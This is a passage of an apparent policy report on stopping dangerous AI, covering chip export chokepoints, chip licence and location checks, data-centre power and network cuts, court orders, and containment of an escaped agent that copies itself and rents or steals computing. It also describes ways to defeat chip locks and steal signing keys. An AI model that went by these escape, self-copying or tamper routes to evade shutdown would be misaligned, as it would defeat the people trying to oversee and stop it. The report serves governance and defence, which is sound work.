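The United States is home to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to the main suppliers of chip-design software and to several makers of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Japan supplies specialised chemicals and machines for coating and processing wafers, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. China also has a chokepoint through its minerals.

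A chip has to pass through all these steps, so a country that controls an irreplaceable one can hold up production on its own. The Dutch government, for example, could stop the supply of new lithography machines without anyone else's approval. But a country that stopped alone would lose the business, face pressure from its allies and give its customers a strong reason to develop a substitute.

An international body could not use these chokepoints without the states that control them. It could vote to stop chip exports, but only the Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, and only Taiwan's authorities can send inspectors into TSMC's fabs. It would need the United States most, because Washington can threaten to cut foreign suppliers off from American technology. A handful of American companies also own most of the AI computing power already installed, which an embargo on new chips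 would not affect.

The governments that control licensing could agree in advance on which events would lead each of them to suspend licences, so that they all acted on the same day instead of waiting for one another. Four or five governments might agree on this more easily than the whole world could agree on a treaty, at least for new chips. Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, so an agreement open only to UN members would leave out the government with authority over the most important factories.

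## Shut-off mechanisms built into AI chips

Export controls have little effect on chips already running in someone else's data centre. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip that reports or limits how the chip is used, might give an authority some control after the sale. No AI chip on the market is known to have a shut-off that a government can operate. However, Nvidia has a working system for checking where its chips are, and the US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips.

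A shut-off built into an AI chip is for places that officials can't physically control, such as a hidden site full of smuggled chips or a country whose government won't cooperate. Officials who can enter a data centre can stop it without one, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, accepts that direct physical control is the most straightforward method.

### How a licence would stop a chip

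The usual design makes the chip depend on a permission that runs out. Petrie's version works as follows.

1. When the chip is switched on, its allowance of work is zero and it can do nothing useful.
2. A small security circuit on the chip generates a long random number. The chip's owner passes this to whoever issues the licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that particular number.
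4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the chip. A public key can recognise a genuine signature but can't produce one.
5. If the signature is genuine, the circuit adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation uses some of it up. At zero, the circuit blocks a task that the rest of the chip depends on, and the chip stops until it gets a new licence.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Taking the chip apart would not reveal the issuer's secret key, because the chip never held it. The method is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. In an emergency, someone could carry the numbers out and the licences back in on a storage device.

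A single security circuit would be an obvious target, so Petrie proposes putting thousands on each chip, each controlling a small but essential job such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuitry. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

Another version would put the check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain common security features, as the H100 appears to. Firmware is much quicker to introduce than a new chip, but a sophisticated attacker may have to defeat only that one safeguard.

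*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes chips that keep running at reduced capacity after their licence expires, instead of stopping completely. This would disrupt a hospital that depends on them less than a full shutdown. But 100,000 chips at a tenth of their normal speed can do as much as 10,000 at full speed, which is more than enough to run an escaped agent.

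### Licences and stop commands

With a remote stop command, a chip runs normally until it receives a signed stop message. This can work in seconds, and nobody has to renew anything to keep the chip running. But Petrie rejects the design because there is no reliable way to get the message to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and offline.

If communication breaks down, a chip that stops only on command keeps running, while one that needs a licence to run eventually stops.

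Whether a stop command or an expiring licence is better depends on who has the chips. For a cooperative cloud company whose machines serve hospitals, the stop command is safer, because the company will leave the machines connected and a fault at the licensing office won't shut down a ward. Smugglers or a hostile government could disconnect the chips, so only the licence would work against them. A chip could also have both, so that officials could send a command to stop every chip they could reach and the rest would stop as their licences ran out.

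### An illustration: how much computing happens before the licences run out

Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licences with renewal dates spread evenly over the month. The issuer then stops renewing them. Some chips stop that day and others almost a month later, so the average delay is 15 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and runs at 40% of that speed, the work they do before stopping is

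100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the chips are still running in the first week, so a developer that could keep reorganising its work as chips dropped out would reach the GPT-4 figure in about seven days. A 30-day licence could interrupt a much larger training run, but it would not stop one the size of GPT-4's.

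Shorter licences leave less time, but they make every chip more dependent on the licensing service. The last column of the table shows how many chips would stop by mistake if that service failed for 12 hours, assuming each chip renews only when its licence expires.

| Licence length | Average delay | Computing before all chips stop | Chips stopped by a 12-hour fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2% |
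| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 7 × 10²² FLOP | 100% |

One-day licences reduce the remaining computing by a factor of 30, but an overnight fault would then stop half the chips. Renewing licences early would mostly solve this problem. If each chip renews its one-day licence every 12 hours, it always has at least 12 hours left, so the same fault would stop none of them. The average delay when officials want a shutdown would rise from 12 hours to 18, which seems worthwhile. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, to leave time to restore communication by another route.

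The example measures licences in days, but Petrie's circuit and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* both measure them in work done. A licence that covers 30 days at full speed lasts 75 days at 40% use. The average chip would have half its allowance left when renewals ended, so the 100,000 chips could still do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An issuer would have to base each allowance on how heavily the owner actually uses the chips. However, Petrie's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a chip that smugglers unplug and ship abroad needs a new licence before it will work again.

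Licences are much better suited to stopping training than to stopping an escaped agent, which may need only a few chips. In the example, 10,000 chips are still running three days before the last 30-day licences expire.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification lets an authority check whether a chip is where its owner says it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. The time between signal and reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

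Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear further away, but can't make it appear closer, provided the chip's identity can't be copied.

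Location verification is good at telling Malaysia from mainland China but poor at identifying a specific building. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If a chip doesn't respond, it may be broken, offline or in a smuggler's warehouse.

Location checks are already in use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from signal delays and data the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to install it. The results will be available for government inspections, and Nvidia will also inspect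 some sites in person. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. Google's parent, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

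These checks can shut off a chip only when combined with licensing, for example if the issuer refuses to renew the licence of any chip whose location can't be verified. Combining the two would be far more effective against smuggling than either measure alone, but it is also what buyers of American chips have most reason to fear.

### Limits on connections, and FlexHEG

A chip could also be permanently limited to exchanging data at high speed with a fixed group of other chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes such groups in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. The chips in a large training run have to share results constantly, so small groups could still run a finished model but would struggle to train a leading one.

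Suppose each group has 256 chips of the kind in the licence example. One group working alone would need about six and a half years to do as much computing as GPT-4's training required. No one would have to renew a licence or inspect the work. But the limit would not stop an AI agent that can run on one group, and developers are getting better at spreading training over slower connections, which would weaken it. It would also be hard to relax for a legitimate project, because it works only if the owner cannot remove it.

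A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing, monitor the chip and block anything that broke its rules. One rule might allow inference but block training runs above a set number of FLOP. The guarantee is "flexible" because the people in charge could change the rules after the chip had been sold. A FlexHEG could also let a developer prove to a foreign inspector that it was obeying a limit without revealing its model.

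FlexHEG would be much more precise than a licence, which applies equally to a dangerous training run and a weather forecast. But the second processor would have to detect forbidden work in code that its owner might disguise, and each extra rule would make the system more complex, which could hide a flaw. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled restrictions on AI work their lowest readiness rating, which is for ideas without even a functional prototype.

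| Mechanism | What it can do | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Show roughly where a chip is | Prototypes on H100 chips by 2025; in use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2026 |
| Licence check in firmware | Stop or slow a chip when its licence runs out | A 2024 design for existing chips |
| Licence checks throughout the chip | The same, with more resistance to tampering | A 2025 design for future chips |
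| Fixed groups of chips | Limit the size of a training run | A proposal |
| FlexHEG | Refuse particular kinds of work | A proposal |

Barnett and colleagues also gave hardware-enabled location tracking the lowest rating. Nvidia's progress since then has been in software, so location checks that rely on specially secured hardware may not be much closer.

### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

A shut-off built into new chips doesn't affect older chips that lack one. In the earlier example of a programme that starts with 100,000 chips and buys 10,000 a month, if every new chip had a shut-off, 79,000 of the programme's 293,000 chips would still lack one after two years. In a month, those 79,000 could do nearly four times as much computing as was used to train GPT-4. The proportion of old chips would fall faster if the programme grew faster, so a shut-off is most useful if chipmakers introduce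 it before a period of rapid growth. A firmware update could add a shut-off to some old chips, but only if their owners agreed to install it.

Someone with enough time, money and physical access may be able to defeat almost any lock. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and treats resisting a determined state as a more ambitious goal. This priority is sensible because unlocking one chip in a laboratory doesn't matter much if every other chip requires the same slow, risky work. A flaw that could be exploited on thousands of chips at once would be far worse.

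The issuer's secret key is a more valuable target, because a thief could use it to sign unlimited licences and keep every chip running. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the key, every chip would permanently stop once its allowance ran out. Extra backups make that less likely but give thieves more copies to steal. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only some of them, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key.

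A stop command has the opposite problem, because a thief who had its key could turn off the chips that hospitals and banks use. Even without a key, someone could threaten customers by attacking the service that renews their licences. Petrie's design is meant to stop anyone using the security circuits to block legitimate work, but no circuit can protect customers from an issuer that is offline or has been bribed.

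### Does the Chip Security Act require a shut-off?

The US bill is about detecting smuggled chips, and its published text does not provide for a shut-off mechanism. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

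The bill's supporters originally considered stronger measures. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he wanted rules to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an earlier version of the bill asked the Commerce Department only to study ways of slowing chips or turning them off.

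Foster's Republican co-sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered the bill as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware. The final defence bill may use different wording, though Eastland reports that negotiators made few changes.

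Even an electronic location check is optional in Huizenga's text. Commerce could instead accept periodic inspections, or statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, rightly points out that periodic inspections are weak unless they come at random or at very short notice, because owners can otherwise prepare for them.

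Under the wording about kill switches, the measure does not direct Commerce to require them, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing so. Huizenga's text also requires Commerce to study ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and lets it require enhanced security mechanisms later. A future Commerce Secretary might argue that these mechanisms include a shut-off. That argument would be difficult to win, since sponsors and industry clearly understood the compromise to be about tracking, but Congress could settle the matter by changing the wording to "may not require".

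Commerce would also have a full year after enactment to issue its final rule. The rule would cover only exported chips, since Huizenga's text excludes those inside the United States. The law would therefore not apply to a dangerous training run by an American developer at home, even if Commerce found a way to require a shut-off.

### The objections of Nvidia and China

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips to be tracked, and American experts' claims that the technology to track chips and disable them remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology, and Nvidia denied that it did.

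Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position the next month in a blog post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent vulnerability that hackers would eventually find, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. His example was the Clipper Chip of the 1990s, an American encryption chip with built-in access for the government. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy one. He also said a built-in switch differs from the tool for wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that tool.

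The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, made a related complaint about the Chip Security Act, opposing its "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, replied that prototypes already ran on H100 chips and that Nvidia had called software location checks feasible. Chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding a location check would require little technical change. The group also complained of a Catch-22, because the industry wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before it would accept a law to deploy it.

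The proponents of location checks have the stronger case. Foster says that Nvidia's technical staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. But the company has since made a tracking tool compulsory for some of its customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be infeasible.

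Reber's argument is much stronger against a shut-off than against a location check, because a compromised location check might reveal where a data centre is, while a compromised shut-off could close it. Supporters can reply that a licence system with a published design is not a *secret* back door and that Petrie's safeguards would reduce the risk of misuse, but nobody has shown that the safeguards work on a real chip in the hands of an attacker. Nvidia's commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make this one wrong.

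China's questioning also shows that talk of a shut-off can affect sales before anyone builds one. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have had other reasons, such as supporting Huawei, but American proposals gave them one they could defend publicly.

### Who would hold the keys?

Petrie leaves open who should decide which chips get licences, but mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement. As long as American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, the simplest arrangement would be for Nvidia to hold the keys under American law, or for the US government to hold them.

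Allies would have good reason to object, because running open-weight models on their own machines would no longer protect them from an order like the one against Fable 5. Washington could turn off the machines as well. A Secretary who could halt two models with a letter might also be able to halt every exported chip by withholding the signatures they need to keep running.

Giving each government the keys to the chips on its own territory would solve that problem, and the government could shut down a criminal or a careless company. But it could also keep renewing the licences of its own dangerous project. Restraining a state requires giving somebody outside it some control over its chips, which most states would refuse. Shared keys are the obvious compromise, though the states would have to agree on voting rules.

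Even if the keys were shared, the chip's designer or manufacturer could have built in a second, undisclosed key, and a buyer would need a way to rule that out. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. China might accept audited chips for some purposes if its own engineers could choose the sample. Nvidia would then have to show China the design of its most valuable product while under pressure not to supply China.

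Governments could offer buyers something in return for accepting a shut-off. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests that chips with a shut-off might be sold to customers who could not otherwise buy them, and Huizenga's text asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A company in a country that can't currently buy advanced chips might well prefer a chip with a foreign-controlled shut-off to no chip, but a company that can already buy chips without one would need a stronger incentive.

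## Cutting a data centre's power and network connections

Turning off a data centre's machines, disconnecting it from the internet or cutting its electricity doesn't require the developer's help, so these methods are the natural fallback when the developer can't or won't act. They are also available now, while shut-offs inside AI chips are still proposals. But American officials have no quick legal way to order a power cut, and a cut might not stop the computing, because dozens of data centres have dropped off the grid at once and kept running on their own power.

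### Who can disconnect what

Electricity reaches a data centre over the utility's lines and passes through the building's backup system before reaching the computers. The operator can stop the computers by opening switches between them and the backup system, and can usually shut down one customer's racks while leaving everyone else's running.

The utility's switches are on the other side of the backup system. When the grid supply fails, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, an uninterruptible power supply takes over instantly, usually from batteries. The batteries last long enough for a generator to start, and the generator then keeps the machines going. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, oversees the reliability of the continent's power grid.)

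After officials cut the grid supply, the site can keep running until its fuel runs out. If it stores enough diesel to run everything for 48 hours, they would have to wait two days for it to stop, or longer if tankers could still get in. The same fuel could last almost three weeks with only a tenth of the machines running, and an escaped agent may need far less than a tenth of a site.

Network carriers can cut off a data centre's traffic if all those serving the building act. An AI agent running there then can't attack a hospital or send a copy of itself elsewhere, but the machines keep running, and the agent could do either again if anyone restored the connection.

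A data centre on backup power may still be online, so cutting the network is more useful than cutting the grid supply against an AI agent that is attacking outsiders. Cutting the network does little to stop a training run in a single building, because the chips and data are already inside. The operator can stop both the agent and the training run by switching off the right machines, so it is worth a lot of effort to get the operator to cooperate.

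### The Virginia disturbances

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Many data centres count such dips and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three in a minute. As a result, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid, and most of it stayed off for hours.

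NERC found that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power, and that the utility had not disconnected anyone. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number of data centres at about 70. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, counts about 60 separate connections to the grid, each between 2 and 85 MW.

In February 2025 another line fault made about 40 data centres switch to backup power at once. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the size of the event at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

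The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power after a line fault. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's members, Wharton (2026) attributes the move to how the facilities respond to voltage changes.

Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events, from which Colgan and colleagues conclude that a utility that disconnected a site on purpose should expect much the same result. Both events were accidents. A deliberate cut could last much longer, and some generators would fail to start or run out of fuel, but operators install the same backup equipment for complete grid outages.

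During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch from the grid to their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning, as Hale reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026). This made sense only because the data centres could keep working without grid power.

Some sites barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, with an announced capacity of about 10,600 MW. Most of these are still plans, and on-site plants have their own weaknesses. For example, officials could cut off the gas supply to a site that burns gas, but that may not be enough to shut it down. In July 2026 a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines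 for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators.

### What a sudden cut does to the grid

A power grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. If a very large customer suddenly disconnects, the grid produces too much. The frequency of the supply rises above its normal level, which is 60 cycles a second in North America, and the voltage rises too. Either can damage equipment or make power plants shut down, which can cause blackouts.

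The 2024 disturbance was mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and returned to normal in about four minutes, while the voltage reached 7% above its nominal level. In 2026, the first data centres to leave the grid removed 2,970 MW of demand, and the resulting jump in voltage made others switch to backup power, removing another 1,099 MW. (PJM's total of 3,800 MW is slightly less than the two figures combined.) Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

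PJM reported no significant harm to reliability, but its large grid was serving almost 100,000 MW at the time. Texas has a smaller, largely separate grid. Its operator estimates that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once would put the whole system at risk of failure, Blunt and Hiller report.

Disconnecting one ordinary data centre therefore poses little danger to the grid. The biggest single loss in 2024, at 85 MW, was about 3% of the Texas limit. The danger comes from a hurried order to black out a whole cluster, or from disconnecting one of the much larger sites that developers are planning. OpenAI expects a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, to need about 3,200 MW. If a campus of that size were in Texas, cutting it off all at once could bring down the grid that supplies the state's hospitals.

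The grid operator could avoid a sudden surplus of power by reducing the data centre's supply in stages while power plants lowered their output. Officials would have to call the grid operator before the utility and accept some delay. Reconnecting the data centre all at once can cause a shortage.

Regulators are starting to include data centres in their rules for grid safety. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable reliability standards for large computing sites and submit the first of them by the end of the year. Rules on how well the sites must tolerate voltage dips should follow in 2027. These standards are meant for accidents and would not authorise anyone to shut down an AI system. But if they led to a register of large sites, with a contact for each who can be reached at night, officials would find the first hour of an AI emergency much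 easier to manage.

### Why officials can't order a power cut quickly

Colgan and colleagues studied whether US officials could cut the power to an AI system if the United States decided tomorrow that the system had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law."

The rules for the power grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility, as Heatmap explains in its account of the paper. Lawmakers also didn't foresee that an autonomous process inside a building could harm people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response. Utilities have emergency procedures for fires and failing lines, but a data centre running an escaped agent may have no electrical fault and be a customer in good standing. A utility that disconnected it at an official's request might later have to justify that in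 court.

The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding out where the agent is physically running, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions should act. Officials would have to overcome all five obstacles. If, for example, they had a 70% chance of overcoming each one, independently of the others, they would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

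Colgan and colleagues also complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example. It sets out in detail who may issue an order, but the order goes to a large developer. In the Brown scenario, the mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns too little for the bill to cover it, and the bill doesn't cover the data centre operator either. The amendment that the British government rejected in September, by contrast, was aimed at data centres.

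Contracts might give utilities this authority faster than new emergency legislation. Under a 25-year agreement, Georgia Power will be able to reduce the electricity it delivers to OpenAI's Effingham County campus by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. OpenAI plans similar agreements for its future American campuses that would specify how much each site can cut, how fast and for how long, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). A utility with such a contract doesn't have to work out during an emergency whether it may act.

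Regulators could make an AI emergency clause a condition of connecting any very large data centre. The Georgia agreement would not be enough as it stands, because it applies only when the grid is under strain and covers less than a third of the site's demand. OpenAI also says its sites might use batteries and on-site generation, so they could draw less from the grid without doing less computing. An emergency clause would therefore have to require the operator to turn off machines and let someone check that it had.

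The Brown analysis covers only the United States. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for China to set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The state owns China's main grid companies, so Beijing could probably have a site disconnected more easily than the US government could. It would still have to find the right site and deal with its backup power.

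### A court order to the operator

If companies won't act, the courts are the realistic route, as Colgan and colleagues conclude. The most useful order would require the data centre operator to switch off particular machines. This would avoid the backup problem and wouldn't affect other customers or the grid. It would also give the operator a defence if the affected customer later sued.

American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when waiting would cause irreparable harm. But officials first need a legal claim and evidence that connects the harm to machines in the data centre. In the Brown scenario, a technical expert might need days to show the judge that the firm's logs were false.

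Ordinary litigation takes far longer. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over gas turbines that supply its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis. The NAACP alleges that xAI needed air-quality permits for at least 27 turbines, totalling at least 495 MW. On 30 October the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), but she had not yet ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction.

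The dispute over permits for xAI's turbines shows what a well-funded company can argue about in court. xAI claimed that the turbines were mobile, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and that the law allowing such suits was unconstitutional. The judge rejected all three arguments in a 28-page opinion. An order to shut down a data centre because of an AI system would have no precedent, so the company would have even more to dispute. The permit case is a poor guide, however, to how fast a judge would move if an AI agent were breaking into hospitals.

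Congress could shorten the process by creating a specific legal ground for such orders, with a judge on call and a short expiry date. It would probably achieve more by protecting operators from lawsuits when they disconnect a customer in good faith at the government's written request. Most data centre operators don't want to host a criminal AI agent, but they fear wrongly disconnecting a paying customer. If the law removed that fear, officials would seldom need a court order.

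### When a power cut would work

Cutting the power makes sense if officials know which hardware the system is running on, the operator refuses to stop it or cannot be reached, and no copies are running elsewhere. A cooperative operator can stop the machines more precisely, and if there are copies elsewhere, the cut stops only the one at that site.

Officials also need a plan for the backup power, such as having police turn away fuel deliveries or enter the site and stop the generators. Police who get inside may be able to switch off the computers directly, so cutting the electricity is mainly a way to pressure an operator who has locked the gates.

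Power cuts are better suited to large training runs, which Colgan and colleagues don't consider because they look only at facilities where models are in use. A run that takes months is still worth stopping even if the order takes two weeks to arrive. The developer can't easily move tens of thousands of chips, and running them all on diesel would be expensive and hard to hide.

The condition that no copies of the agent are running elsewhere is the hardest to verify. An agent that has been active for weeks has had plenty of time to copy itself to other computers, and officials may only find out that it did when the attacks continue after the power is cut.

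### Finding a system that has spread

In the appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett and colleagues would start by finding the physical hardware, for example by tracing a network address. In their optimistic case, the system has spread to a few data centres that investigators can easily locate and shut off. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or across a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker has taken over. Watermarks in a model's output and software that recognises AI-written text might help investigators, but the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible."

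RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness for loss of control describes ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, as essential but possibly insufficient. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The study also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials could spend the early period, when containment is easiest, arguing over whether there is an emergency.

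RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that governments track computing resources better, and that developers regularly rehearse their procedures. None of this requires a technical breakthrough, unlike the better containment methods RAND also calls for.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to respond to rogue AI agents. They most needed attribution, meaning knowledge of who or what was responsible. Without it, nobody can choose which data centre to disconnect, and the right response to a foreign government's cyberattack could be disastrous if the attacker were an escaped agent.

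### Slowing its spread

Officials who can't find every copy can try to stop the system from making more. To get more computing power, an agent has to rent or steal it. Renting requires an account and money, so Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, where an agent could earn money. They also suggest finding and fixing security flaws in advance, and running publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with a rogue system.

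Such checks don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, each sets up *r* new copies a day on average, and defenders then find and remove a fraction *d* of the total. The number of copies the next day is

today's copies × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *d*).

The figures in the table are invented.

| New copies per copy each day (*r*) | Share removed each day (*d*) | Copies after 30 days |
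|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 34,000 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 42 |

If each copy makes an average of half a new copy a day, the defenders lose even if they remove a quarter of the system daily. Checks that cut the growth rate to 0.2 new copies per copy each day help as much as raising daily removals from 25% to 40%. If investigators are already finding all the copies they can, making new accounts harder to open may be the only way to win.

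In practice, the removal rate would probably fall because the easiest copies to find would go first, and a few dozen survivors could start multiplying again as soon as the checks were relaxed. Identity checks would not stop copies from running on stolen computers, or an agent from using a real firm's account, like the one in the Brown scenario. Payment companies might have caught that agent by asking why hundreds of hacked organisations were suddenly paying the same consultant.

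Requiring proof of humanity would also burden many people. Those without identity documents could lose access to work, and a register of who uses which online service would be valuable to thieves and governments. It would be reasonable to always require strict checks for renting large amounts of computing power, and to keep the wider checks ready for an emergency.

Barnett and colleagues also want circuit breakers in systems where an AI could set off a chain of failures, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. The breakers would limit the damage even if nobody could find the AI responsible.

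### The last resorts

For a system that has spread widely across personal computers and other machines outside data centres, Barnett and colleagues suggest further research into three extreme measures: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and releasing pervasive cyber weapons. They say it is unclear whether shutting down such a system is technically feasible. Measures on this scale would fall into Gruetzemacher's Class 2, where the side effects are themselves catastrophic.

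Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a local cutoff technically trivial, has examined the global options in more detail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might be able to use quickly and without other countries' help.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. Vermeer thinks the effect on the AI is highly uncertain, because buildings and modern equipment provide varying amounts of protection. The pulse would do enormous damage to the power supply and other critical infrastructure, which people might need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

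Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate. But engineers designed the internet to keep working after losing many of its parts, and private companies and governments around the world control its infrastructure. Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would be fully effective, and it would severely disrupt essential services. Existing copies would also keep running, and people would have to organise the work of removing them without the internet.

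The third option is specialised AI that would compete with the rogue system for computing resources or remove it from infected machines. This would do the least damage if it worked, but it is the most speculative option, and the authorities could lose control of the AI they release.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread around the world, and that preventing such a situation is therefore paramount. His assessment is preliminary and leaves out local measures, so it isn't an argument against being able to disconnect a data centre. Where officials can identify specific targets, he thinks cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, or even a region, would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse. A regional cut would still need the grid operator's help, for the reasons seen in Virginia.

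He also warns against relying on one country's ability to act alone at short notice. A government that used any of the global options would disable other countries' infrastructure as well as its own, and unless it had communicated with those countries beforehand, they would have little reason to believe that an AI was the target.

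## An off-switch controlled by many states

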